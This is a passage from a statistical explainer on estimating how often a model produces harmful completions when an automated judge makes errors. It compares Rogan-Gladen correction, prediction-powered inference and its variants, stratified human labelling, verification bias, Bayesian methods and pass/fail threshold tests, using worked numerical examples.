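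In the running example, the raw rate is more accurate than the corrected rate with 400 labels. The raw rate has a bias of 0.64 points and a standard error of 0.20 points, so its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.67 points. The corrected rate's typical error is 1.1 points. The products of errors also make the corrected rate about 0.1 points too high on average, according to Lee and colleagues' second-order formula, but this is too little to matter here. The evaluator would need about 1,260 random labels before the corrected rate became more accurate than the raw rate.

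The raw rate is still unsafe to report. Its error is small here because the true rate of 3.36% is fairly close to 5.5%, where this judge's false alarms and misses cancel. If 20% of completions were harmful, the raw rate would be 4.4 points too low, while the corrected rate with 400 labels would have a standard error of 1.7 points. An evaluator without human labels can't tell which of these situations applies.

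Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ranked the six Chatbot Arena models by win rate. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw rates never gave the same order as the human votes, while the corrected rates did in 37% of the random splits. GPT-4.1 was a better judge, and its raw rates matched the human order in 86% of splits. Correcting them with 10% of the votes reduced that to 46%. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the corrected rates matched the human order in 75% of splits and the raw rates in 61%.

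### Would the labels be better spent without the judge?

An evaluator with 400 random human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of completions that people called harmful. In the running example, that share has a standard error of 0.90 points, compared with 1.1 for the corrected rate, so using the judge's 10,000 labels makes the estimate less precise. The correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores the fact that people called about 13 of the 400 random completions harmful, which is a direct estimate of the rate. Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels in both ways.

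Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction wins. Suppose that the evaluation set is unlimited and that the calibration set is a large random sample. The corrected rate then has the smaller variance if

$$\theta(1-\theta) > \frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0)+\theta\,q_1(1-q_1)}{J^2}$$

The left side divided by m is the variance of the human-only estimate, and the right side divided by m is the variance of the corrected estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate has the lower variance when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, that range widens to between 6% and 94%. If both are below about 85%, the corrected estimate never has the lower variance.

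The condition can also be applied to the safety judges whose error rates appear in the previous section.

| Judge | J | True rates at which the correction beats human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.70 | 6% to 55% |
| JADES, tested by Mu | 0.88 | 5% to 90% |
| JailbreakBench, tested by Mu | 0.64 | None |
| Timm and colleagues | 0.74 | 6% to 65% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.76 | 21% to 72% |

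These ranges are calculated as if the published error rates were exact, so their endpoints are approximate. Still, none of the judges would help at a true rate of 1% or 2%, which is the likely rate for a well-behaved model.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, and none met the condition at any true win rate. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. Whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when Lee and colleagues used it to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

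The comparison assumes that the evaluator labels completions at random and uses the labels for one model only. Choosing which completions to label can reduce the correction's variance. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on several models, one calibration set can be used to correct the estimates for all of them, whereas a human-only estimate needs new labels for each model.

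## How does prediction-powered inference use a small set of human labels?

Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. They designed it for scientific datasets in which a machine-learning model predicts a value for every item but only a few items have been measured. When an automated judge is used to evaluate AI behavior, the judge's label is the prediction and the human label is the measurement.

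### Subtracting the judge's average error

The evaluator starts with the raw rate on the evaluation set. Then, for each completion in the calibration set, the evaluator subtracts the human label from the judge's label, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. A false alarm gives +1, a miss gives −1 and a correct label gives 0. The average of these differences estimates how far the judge overcounts, and PPI subtracts it from the raw rate:

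$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}}=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Here Y is the human label and Ŷ is the judge's label. In the calibration set from the previous section, the judge flagged 9 of 13 harmful completions and 6 of 387 harmless ones. With six false alarms and four misses, it overcounted by two in 400, or 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the raw rate of 4.00% gives a PPI estimate of 3.50%.

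If the calibration set is a random sample of the completions being evaluated, this estimate is right on average for any judge, even one that is inaccurate or whose error rate varies by subject. The judge's average label has the same expected value, p, in both sets, so the two cancel on average and leave the average human label, whose expected value is θ.

PPI requires people to label a random sample of the completions. If they reviewed only the 400 completions that the judge flagged in the running example, the average error would be 40 percentage points, and PPI would give a harmful rate of −36%.

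The variance has one part for each set. Each difference in the calibration set is −1, 0 or 1, so its square is 1 whenever the judge is wrong. The average square is therefore the judge's overall error rate, w, which counts false alarms and misses together. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance of one difference, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}})=\frac{w-(p-\theta)^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

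In the running example, the judge is wrong on 2.56% of completions. With 400 human labels, PPI's standard error is 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for human labels alone and 1.11 for Rogan-Gladen. PPI doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge can't inflate its variance the way it inflates Rogan-Gladen's.

### Choosing how much to rely on the judge

PPI can still be less precise than using the human labels alone. The retrained model has a true rate of 0.5%, but the same judge is wrong on about 1.8% of that model's completions, mostly through false alarms. Because the judge's errors are more common than harmful completions, estimating their rate from 400 completions is noisier than estimating the harmful rate directly. PPI has a standard error of 0.68 points, about twice the 0.35 points from human labels alone.

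Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by putting a weight, λ, on the judge's labels:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_{\mathrm{cal}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\mathrm{eval}}-\hat p_{\mathrm{cal}})$$

The first term is the share of the calibration set that people called harmful. The bracket compares the judge's flag rates in the two sets. In the example, the judge flagged 4.00% of the evaluation set but only 3.75% of the calibration set, which suggests that the calibration set happened to include slightly too few harmful completions. PPI++ therefore adjusts the human share of 3.25% upwards, and λ controls the size of the adjustment.

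The formula gives plain PPI when λ is 1 and the human-only estimate when λ is 0. Any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the term in brackets is zero on average. Survey statisticians already knew PPI for an average as the difference estimator and PPI++ as the generalized regression estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*.

The choice of λ affects the variance, which is a quadratic in λ:

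$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}-\frac{2\lambda\,C}{m}+\lambda^2\,p(1-p)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

C is the covariance between the human and judge labels, which measures how much they rise and fall together. For two-valued labels it equals Jθ(1 − θ). Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{J\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

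In the running example λ* is 0.57, and the standard error falls to 0.70 points.

An uninformative judge has a J of 0, so λ* is also 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related method for ranking models, which gives each pair of models its own λ. The average λ approached 0 when the judge was uninformative and 1 when it was perfect.

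But λ* also depends on how common the behavior is. For the retrained model, λ* is only 0.17, even though the judge and its J are the same. The variance is symmetric around λ*, so plain PPI (λ = 1) has lower variance than human labels alone (λ = 0) only if λ* is above one half, which it barely is in the running example.

### The gain comes from correlation

Putting λ* back into the variance shows what the judge is worth:

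$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left[1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+m/n}\right],\qquad \rho=J\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}}$$

The fraction in front is the human-only variance, and ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also describes the best λ as closely related to this correlation. If the labels are strongly correlated, the judge's flag rate in the calibration set reveals much of the chance error from sampling, and PPI++ can remove that part.

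In the running example ρ is 0.64, so ρ² is 0.41, and PPI++ cuts the variance by 40%. Labelling more completions with the judge would hardly help, because even an unlimited evaluation set would cut the variance by only 41%, lowering the standard error from 0.70 to 0.69. To halve the human-only standard error, the evaluator would need a judge whose labels had a correlation of about 0.87 with the human labels.

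The next table applies the formula to the FAR.AI and ATTCK-R judges, which have almost the same J value. It shows the most that each judge could reduce variance, given unlimited judge labels and constant error rates across models.

| True rate | FAR.AI judge | ATTCK-R judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 57% | 36% |
| 50% | 58% | 57% |

When the true rate is 50%, either judge more than doubles the value of each human label. When it is 1%, the ATTCK-R judge adds almost nothing. Nearly all of its flags are then false alarms, so its flag rate in the calibration set is a poor indicator of how many harmful completions that set happens to include.

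### The same estimate from two groups

When labels have only two values, splitting the calibration set by the judge's verdict gives a simpler way to compute PPI++ and makes λ easier to interpret. People called 9 of the 15 completions that the judge flagged harmful (60%), and 4 of the 385 that it did not flag (1.04%).

Now apply those shares to all 10,400 completions, of which the judge flagged 415:

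$$\frac{415\times 60\%+9{,}985\times 1.04\%}{10{,}400}=3.39\%$$

PPI++ gives the same 3.39%. The share of completions that are harmful is 0.59 higher among those the judge flags than among those it doesn't, and multiplying this difference by n/(n + m) gives the λ of 0.57. So λ is essentially this difference, and it is zero when flagged and unflagged completions are equally likely to be harmful, because the flags then carry no information about harm.

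Chen and colleagues prove that, for two-valued labels, no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in large samples unless it makes further assumptions. They also show that maximum likelihood achieves the same variance. Maximum likelihood picks the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make the observed labels most probable. These three numbers can be replaced by three shares: the share of completions that the judge flags, the harmful share among flagged completions and the harmful share among unflagged ones. The probability of the data is then a product of three factors, one for each share, and each factor is largest when its share equals the observed one. Combining the observed shares gives the weighted average above.

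The equivalence holds because a straight line can always pass through two points, which here are the harmful shares for the two verdicts. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, one λ may not fit all five levels. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with a three-level score, estimating the average human value separately at each level gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when those averages did not fall on a straight line.

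Weighting by verdict also keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. Plain PPI can fall outside that range. For the retrained model, it would give an estimate of −0.25% if the calibration set had nine more false alarms than misses. The weighted estimate can still mislead. If people find no harmful completions among the 400, both shares are zero, so the estimate is zero and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

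### Four estimates from the same 400 labels

The table compares the methods for both versions of the model. The third column shows how many random human labels would give the same precision without a judge. All the figures come from large-sample formulas and assume that completions are independent.

| Estimate | Standard error at a true rate of 3.36% (points) | Equivalent number of human labels alone | Standard error at a true rate of 0.5% (points) |
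|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.11 | 262 | 0.96 |
| Human labels alone | 0.90 | 400 | 0.35 |
| PPI | 0.82 | 479 | 0.68 |
| PPI++ | 0.70 | 662 | 0.33 |

At 3.36%, with the same judge, 400 labels are worth about 660 under PPI++ but only 262 under Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ needs about 440 labels to become more accurate than the uncorrected rate, while Rogan-Gladen needs about 1,260.

The variance formulas also show that, in large samples, PPI++ is equivalent to an average of the human-only and Rogan-Gladen estimates, weighted by their precision. In the worked example, the weights are about 60% for the human-only estimate of 3.25% and 40% for the Rogan-Gladen estimate of 3.62%, which gives 3.4%. Rogan-Gladen alone uses information from the judge but leaves out the human-only estimate, which is the more precise of the two.

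With the calibration set above, the estimated standard error of PPI++ is 0.70 points. Chen and colleagues build their intervals on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of θ/(1 − θ), which works better near 0 and 100% and can't produce limits outside that range. On that scale the 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 5.1%, compared with 1.4% to 6.2% for the Lang-Reiczigel interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

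When the true rate is 0.5%, using the judge lowers the standard error only from 0.35 to 0.33 percentage points, even with the best possible λ.

### Estimating λ has a cost

The formulas above use the best λ, which an evaluator has to estimate from the same small calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but that guarantee is for large samples. Mani and colleagues analyzed small samples, where an evaluator would most want to supplement the human labels with the judge's.

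They found that a weak judge can make PPI++ less accurate than human labels alone, because the error in estimating λ outweighs what the judge contributes. If both sets of labels followed a bell curve, PPI++ would help only if their correlation exceeded

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m-2}}$$

With 400 labels the threshold is 0.05, which almost any judge would pass. With 20 labels it is 0.24.

Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate creates two further problems. First, it slightly biases the estimate. In the running example, Mani and colleagues' formula gives a bias of −0.14 points if the evaluator takes the variance of the judge's labels from a very large evaluation set. Weighting by verdict avoids this bias, as long as the calibration set contains both flagged and unflagged completions. Second, the usual standard error treats λ as known, so it is always smaller than the human-only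 standard error, even when the true error is larger.

Mani and colleagues saw the effect in protein data, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real labels. With 20 labels, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the human-only intervals did.

Their remedy is cross-fitting. The evaluator splits the calibration set in half, chooses λ on one half and computes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias, and in the protein data it brought coverage back to the human-only level. But each λ now rests on half as many labels, which raises the correlation threshold to

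$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m/2-2}}$$

or 0.07 with 400 labels.

These thresholds are too optimistic for rare behaviors. Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance for cross-fitting that doesn't assume a bell curve. For the running example, with unlimited judge labels, it gives a standard error of 0.76 points, compared with 0.69 if λ were known and 0.90 with human labels alone.

For the retrained model, the same formula gives 0.37 points, slightly worse than the 0.35 from human labels alone. Cross-fitting does worse even though the correlation is 0.35, five times the threshold. Each half of the calibration set would contain about one harmful completion on average, far too few to estimate λ well. An evaluator who expects a rate this low and has only 400 random labels might as well report the human share.

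### How the methods compare in tests

Chen and colleagues rank the methods by their variance in large samples. PPI++, weighting by verdict and maximum likelihood tie for the lowest variance, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan-Gladen. The ranking holds at every true rate for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. It doesn't include using human labels alone. PPI++ with the best λ never does worse than human labels alone, but plain PPI and Rogan-Gladen can, and both do at a true rate of 0.5%.

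Simulations tested the theory on datasets of 2,000 items with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 60%, 70% or 80%, and about 20, 100 or 200 items had human labels. Each combination was simulated 1,000 times, using 90% intervals.

When sensitivity and specificity were equal, all the corrected intervals had roughly the right coverage, although the Rogan-Gladen intervals were so wide that they often contained the true rate more than 90% of the time. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With only 20 labels, perhaps three of them positive, the estimate of sensitivity was typically off by 30 percentage points.

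A tenfold gap is more than most safety evaluators should expect. The simulated judges have J values between 0.2 and 0.6, while four of the five safety judges compared earlier are above 0.6. In the running example, where J is 0.70, Rogan-Gladen's standard error is only 1.6 times as large as PPI++'s. The simulations also include no true rates below 10%, so they don't test the low rates at which estimating λ becomes difficult.

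Chen and colleagues then used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes, and the true win rates were 45%, 50% and 52%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. They used a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set and repeated the split 1,000 times.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval (points) | Coverage |
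|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 | About 90% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |

The uncorrected intervals' coverage ranged from nearly perfect to 0%, depending on the judge and the pair of models. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were reliable only because they spanned most of the possible range.

The test shows that PPI++ is much safer than Rogan-Gladen when the judge is poor, but it doesn't show that the judge was worth using. The two judges had J values between 0.14 and 0.46 on these comparisons. Chen and colleagues don't report intervals from the human votes alone, but for 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide. That is slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals, so these judges probably added little or nothing.

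### What the ranking assumes

The ranking assumes that people label a random subset of the completions. If they deliberately label more of the flagged ones, the simple averages in PPI and PPI++ no longer apply, and the evaluator has to reweight the labels. Sargent and colleagues do this for platforms that choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes. They divide each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that comparison.

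The proofs also assume that completions are independent and that both sets grow large in a fixed proportion. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Chen and colleagues make a milder claim than the theorem, that the PPI approach is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

The ranking compares methods that all use human labels on the tested model's own completions. Fiedler points out that PPI++ generally needs these labels, so it can't share one calibration set between models as Rogan-Gladen can. An evaluator with 20 models and money for 400 labels would have 20 labels per model for PPI++, or 400 for one shared estimate of the judge's errors. PPI++ did keep close to 95% coverage in Fiedler's simulations of the gap between two models' accuracy, even as J fell.

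## Which completions should people label when the behavior is rare?

In a random sample of 400 completions from the running example, only about 13 are harmful and the judge flags only about 16. Annotators therefore spend most of their time reading harmless completions that the judge already labelled correctly. An evaluator could instead choose in advance how many completions to include from each group, grouping them either by the judge's verdict (flagged or unflagged) or by true class (harmful or harmless).

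This choice determines what the evaluator can estimate by simple counting.

| How the evaluator chooses completions | Sensitivity and specificity | Harmful share among flagged and unflagged completions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Right on average | Right on average |
| By the judge's verdict | Distorted | Right on average |
| By true class | Right on average | Distorted |

Rogan-Gladen needs the middle column, and weighting by verdict needs the last one. Mixing them up can ruin the estimate.

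### How a balanced sample can go wrong

Suppose people label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged completions. Of the flagged ones, about 120 are harmful and 80 are false alarms. Of the unflagged ones, about 2 are harmful and 198 are harmless. If the evaluator pools all 400, the judge appears to catch 120 of 122 harmful completions, a sensitivity of 98%, and to clear 198 of 278 harmless ones, a specificity of 71%. The real figures are almost the other way round, 71% and 98%. Rogan-Gladen then gives

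$$\frac{0.040+0.712-1}{0.984+0.712-1}=-36\%$$

Flagged completions make up half of the pooled sample but only 4% of the 10,000, so false alarms look more common than they are and misses look rarer. A rate of −36% is obviously wrong, but an evaluator who published only the sensitivity and specificity might not notice the problem. FAR.AI's partly balanced sample may have some of the same distortion.

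The remedy is the weighting by verdict from the previous section. With h1 for the harmful share among flagged completions and h0 for the share among unflagged ones, it gives

$$\hat\theta=p\,h_1+(1-p)\,h_0=0.04\times 60\%+0.96\times 1\%=3.36\%$$

The human labels give this estimate a standard error of about 0.69 percentage points. Chance in which completions the model produced adds only about 0.01. (As before, these figures treat completions as independent.)

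But 400 random labels, weighted in the same way, also give 0.69. The balanced sample measures the flagged group much better but the unflagged group worse. The unflagged group matters more because it is 24 times as large. With 200 labels in each group, 96% of the variance comes from the two misses in the unflagged group.

### Verification bias

Epidemiologists call the error in the pooled figures verification bias. In medicine, it arises because patients who test positive usually get a definitive test and those who test negative often don't. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an imaginary cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among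 patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%, but correcting for the bias changes these to 57% and 91%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the patients who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the others have the disease, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. In the running example, the estimated number of harmful completions is 240 among the 400 flagged (60%) and 96 among the 9,600 unflagged (1%). Sensitivity is then 240/336, or 71.4%, and Rogan-Gladen again gives a rate of 3.36%.

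Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 diagnostic studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias but their authors did not recognize it.

### The best split between flagged and unflagged

If people label k1 flagged and k0 unflagged completions, the variance from the labels is

$$\frac{p^2\,h_1(1-h_1)}{k_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,h_0(1-h_0)}{k_0}$$

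One more label in a group reduces that group's term by roughly the term divided by the number of labels already there. At the best split, the two reductions are equal, since otherwise moving a label from one group to the other would help. Setting them equal gives

$$\frac{k_0}{k_1}=\frac{(1-p)\sqrt{h_0(1-h_0)}}{p\sqrt{h_1(1-h_1)}}=\frac{0.96\times 0.0995}{0.04\times 0.490}=4.9$$

About 83% of the 400 labels, or 332, should therefore go to unflagged completions and the other 68 to flagged ones. This lowers the standard error to 0.58 points, from 0.69 for PPI++ with 400 random labels. Without a judge, people would have to label about 940 random completions to reach 0.58 points and about 660 to reach 0.69.

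The evaluator doesn't know h1 and h0 beforehand, but a rough guess or a small pilot is enough, because any split that gives between 70% and 90% of the labels to unflagged completions has a standard error within 4% of the minimum. A random sample gives unflagged completions 96% of the labels, which leaves too few for flagged ones.

For the retrained model, with a true rate of 0.5%, the best split is again about 83% unflagged, and the standard error is 0.23 points, compared with 0.33 for PPI++ with random labels. Choosing which completions to label by the judge's verdict can therefore make the judge useful at a rate where it hardly helped with random labels. But the 0.23 figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because only about 14 of the retrained model's 9,800 unflagged completions are harmful, and a sample of 332 would contain none of them 62% of the time.

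### Choosing by true class

Lee and colleagues allocate labels between truly positive and truly negative completions instead. Their rule, for a judge with sensitivity and specificity near 100%, is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac1p-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

In the running example the ratio is 5.8, which means labeling 341 harmless completions and 59 harmful ones. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates for this formula from a pilot of about ten completions per class. In their simulations with 200 labels, the rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

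Choosing which completions to label, instead of sampling them at random, reduces the error only slightly here. The standard error of the Rogan-Gladen estimate falls from 1.11 points to 1.04, and the optimal allocation would only lower it to 1.03. Most of the error comes from estimating the judge's specificity, and nearly all randomly sampled completions already help with that because they don't contain the behavior.

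The rule is also hard to follow, because nobody knows a completion's true class until someone has labelled it. Finding 59 harmful completions by random sampling would take about 1,760 labels, and finding ten for the pilot would take about 300. The evaluator could find them much faster among the flagged completions, but verification bias would then make the judge's estimated sensitivity 100%, because the judge would have caught every harmful completion in the sample. Choosing by true class makes more sense when a labelled collection of harmful responses already exists, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on those responses as on the new ones.

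### More than two groups

Many judges give a score as well as a verdict, and the score can show where the misses are likely to be. Suppose 600 of the 9,600 unflagged completions had borderline scores, and those 600 included 80 of the 96 misses. Applying the same allocation rule to three groups would assign about a quarter of the labels to flagged completions, a quarter to borderline ones and half to the rest. The standard error would fall to 0.39 points. These numbers are invented, and the gain would be much smaller if most of the misses had scores far from the borderline.

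Adam Fisch and colleagues developed a stratified version of PPI. As Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, the method computes PPI++ separately in each group, with a separate λ, and averages the results, weighted by group size. One version also allocates human labels by expected uncertainty, which it calculates from the judge's confidence. If the judge is overconfident in its negative labels, this version will assign too few human labels to the group containing the cases the judge missed.

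Shen and colleagues divide completions into three equal groups by confidence score. That is reasonable when failures are common, but in the running example each group would hold about 3,300 completions, far too many to isolate the 400 flagged ones. When the behavior is rare, an evaluator should probably keep the flagged completions in their own group and divide only the rest by score.

Active versions of PPI give each completion its own probability of being labelled, which is higher where the judge seems unsure. The evaluator divides each observed error by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. But the probabilities can't be too low. If a completion with a 1% chance of selection turned out to be a miss, it would count as 100 misses and add one percentage point to a rate calculated over 10,000 completions.

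### When there are hardly any misses to find

Under any of these designs, the estimate may depend on a few completions. Here is what could happen with the balanced sample if people always found 120 harmful completions among the 200 flagged ones.

| Misses found in 200 unflagged completions | Chance of this | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% | 2.40% |
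| 1 | 27% | 83% | 2.88% |
| 2 | 27% | 71% | 3.36% |
| 3 | 18% | 63% | 3.84% |
| 4 | 9% | 56% | 4.32% |

Each miss stands for 48 completions, so one annotator's decision on one borderline answer can move the rate by half a point and sensitivity by more than ten points. Cronin and Vickers found a similar example in a published study of a test for cervical cancer. Of the 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination. The study found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single false negative would have lowered that figure to 70%.

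Their simulations suggest that the number of misses matters more than the number of labels. They simulated screening 5,000 people and estimated the area under the curve, which summarizes a test's accuracy across all thresholds. When only 10% of people had the definitive test but a fair number of them had low scores, 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When 60% had it but hardly any of them had low scores, the intervals contained the true value 67% of the time.

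The normal interval fails partly because its width depends on the same small count of misses. If people find no misses, the unflagged group adds nothing to the standard error, and the interval in the first row of the table runs from about 2.1% to 2.7%, which excludes the true rate of 3.36%. This happens in 13% of samples, so the interval's coverage is about 87%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested several intervals for a single share on small samples and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data. For two misses in 200, the normal interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, while Wilson's runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for samples below 100. On paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap methods reached the intended coverage even at 100. Resampling can't help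 when there are no misses, because every resample would have none either.

For zero misses, there is a simple exact bound. If a share x of unflagged completions is harmful, the chance that 300 random ones are all harmless is (1 − x)^300. This chance drops to 5% when

$$x=1-0.05^{1/300}=0.99\%$$

So at 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the unflagged group is harmful. (When no misses are found, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of labels.) That still allows about 95 misses among the 9,600, which would put the judge's sensitivity at 72%. For the retrained model, the same result would allow 97 misses against 36 detected harmful completions. Its true rate could be as high as 1.3%, nearly four times the detected rate of 0.36%. Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels with no misses.

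### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. The posterior still allows for errors even when the observed error rate is zero.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, applied this approach to a disputed survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 residents, 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. The original researchers adjusted for demographics and reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. In validation studies, the test was negative for 399 of 401 uninfected samples and positive for 103 of 122 infected ones. Gelman and Carpenter modeled the three sets of counts together, treating every prevalence, sensitivity and specificity from 0 to 100% as equally likely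 before seeing the data. Their 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 1.8%.

The reason is that specificity is uncertain. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would explain all 50 positives, and two false positives in 401 samples don't rule out that rate. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) analyzed the same survey and found that the posterior had a second peak at zero. A standard error based on a linear approximation, like the one for Rogan-Gladen, can miss such a peak because it only describes uncertainty near the main estimate.

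The prior matters more when there is less data. Suppose again that people find no misses in 300 unflagged completions. If every miss rate is equally likely beforehand, the posterior average miss rate is 0.33%, or about 32 misses in 9,600. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives half as many misses, and the data can't show which prior is better.

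Gelman and Carpenter ran into the same difficulty when they let the test's accuracy vary between validation studies. They had 13 studies of specificity but only three of sensitivity. With a weak prior on how much sensitivity varied, the interval for prevalence was 0 to 16%. A stronger prior narrowed it to 0.1% to 2.1%. They argue that any reasonable analysis would depend on such assumptions, and that a Bayesian analysis makes the dependence explicit. That seems right, but an evaluator who reports a Bayesian rate for a very rare behavior should also report the result under a different prior.

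### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

Shen and colleagues' constrained maximum likelihood method uses outside knowledge to set hard bounds on the judge's error rates. Without those bounds, it is ordinary maximum likelihood, which matches PPI++ in large samples.

If the evaluator in the running example knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, Shen and colleagues' formula would give a standard error of 0.27 points with 400 random labels, compared with 0.70 for PPI++. In practice, they set the bounds from the same human labels that enter the likelihood, and the gains are much smaller. They estimated how often Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gives unsafe responses and how often a toxicity classifier makes errors. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, which is equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. Combining the bounds with groups based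 on the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to 23% for the classifier and by more than 30% for Alpaca when labels were scarce.

The gain may be modest partly because bounds change the answer only when the unconstrained estimate falls outside them, and bounds computed from the same labels will usually contain it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels for both. Their controlled simulations also use failure rates between 40% and 60%, so they provide little evidence about rare behaviors.

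Wrong bounds on the error rates cause a bias that more data can't remove. Shen and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at assumed values. In the running example, assuming a false-positive rate one point too high would make the estimate about 1.3 points too low, while the same mistake about sensitivity would change it by only 0.04 points. Fixing the false-positive rate would be better than estimating it only if the assumed value were within about half a point of the truth, and few evaluators could justify such a precise assumption for a new model. Wide bounds are safer, but bounds of 0 to 10% on the false-positive rate add almost no information when the behavior occurs 3% of the time.

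### Is the rate below a limit?

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model is safe enough, meaning that its failure rate is below an agreed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns Rogan-Gladen into a test for this. The test uses the straight line from earlier to calculate the raw rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the raw rate and in both of the judge's error rates. The model passes if its raw rate is below the result. The aim is for a model at the limit to pass no more than 5% of the time.

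With a limit of 5%, the judge in the running example would report 5.14% for a model exactly at the limit. The margin with 400 random labels is about 1.5 points, so a model's raw rate must be 3.65% or lower to pass. The model in the example has a raw rate of 4.00%, so it fails even though its true rate is 3.36%. It would probably also fail with human labels alone, because passing would require 12 or fewer harmful completions among the 400, and the expected number is 13. Dividing the labels 83 to 17 by verdict would do better. If the counts came out as expected, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the log-odds scale would be about 4.5%, and the model would narrowly pass.

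Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a safe model. In this example, the condition requires J² to exceed 0.94, but J² is 0.49. They also report that tests based on PPI usually have more power than theirs. They defend their method as a diagnostic tool because it shows how the judge's two error rates affect the decision. This helps in choosing a judge but isn't a strong reason to use the less powerful test for the final decision.

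Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control false passes in finite samples, but their theorem only bounds the false-pass rate by 5% plus a remainder. The remainder shrinks with the square root of each sample size, including the number of truly positive completions in the calibration set, so it could be substantial with 13 of those. In the experiments, the false-pass rate stayed near 5%, but the main simulation used a limit of 25%. Feng and colleagues warn that the normal approximation may break down when failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds as a remedy. They also say that evaluators should choose their judge on separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration set makes false passes more likely.

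### Comparing models with few labels

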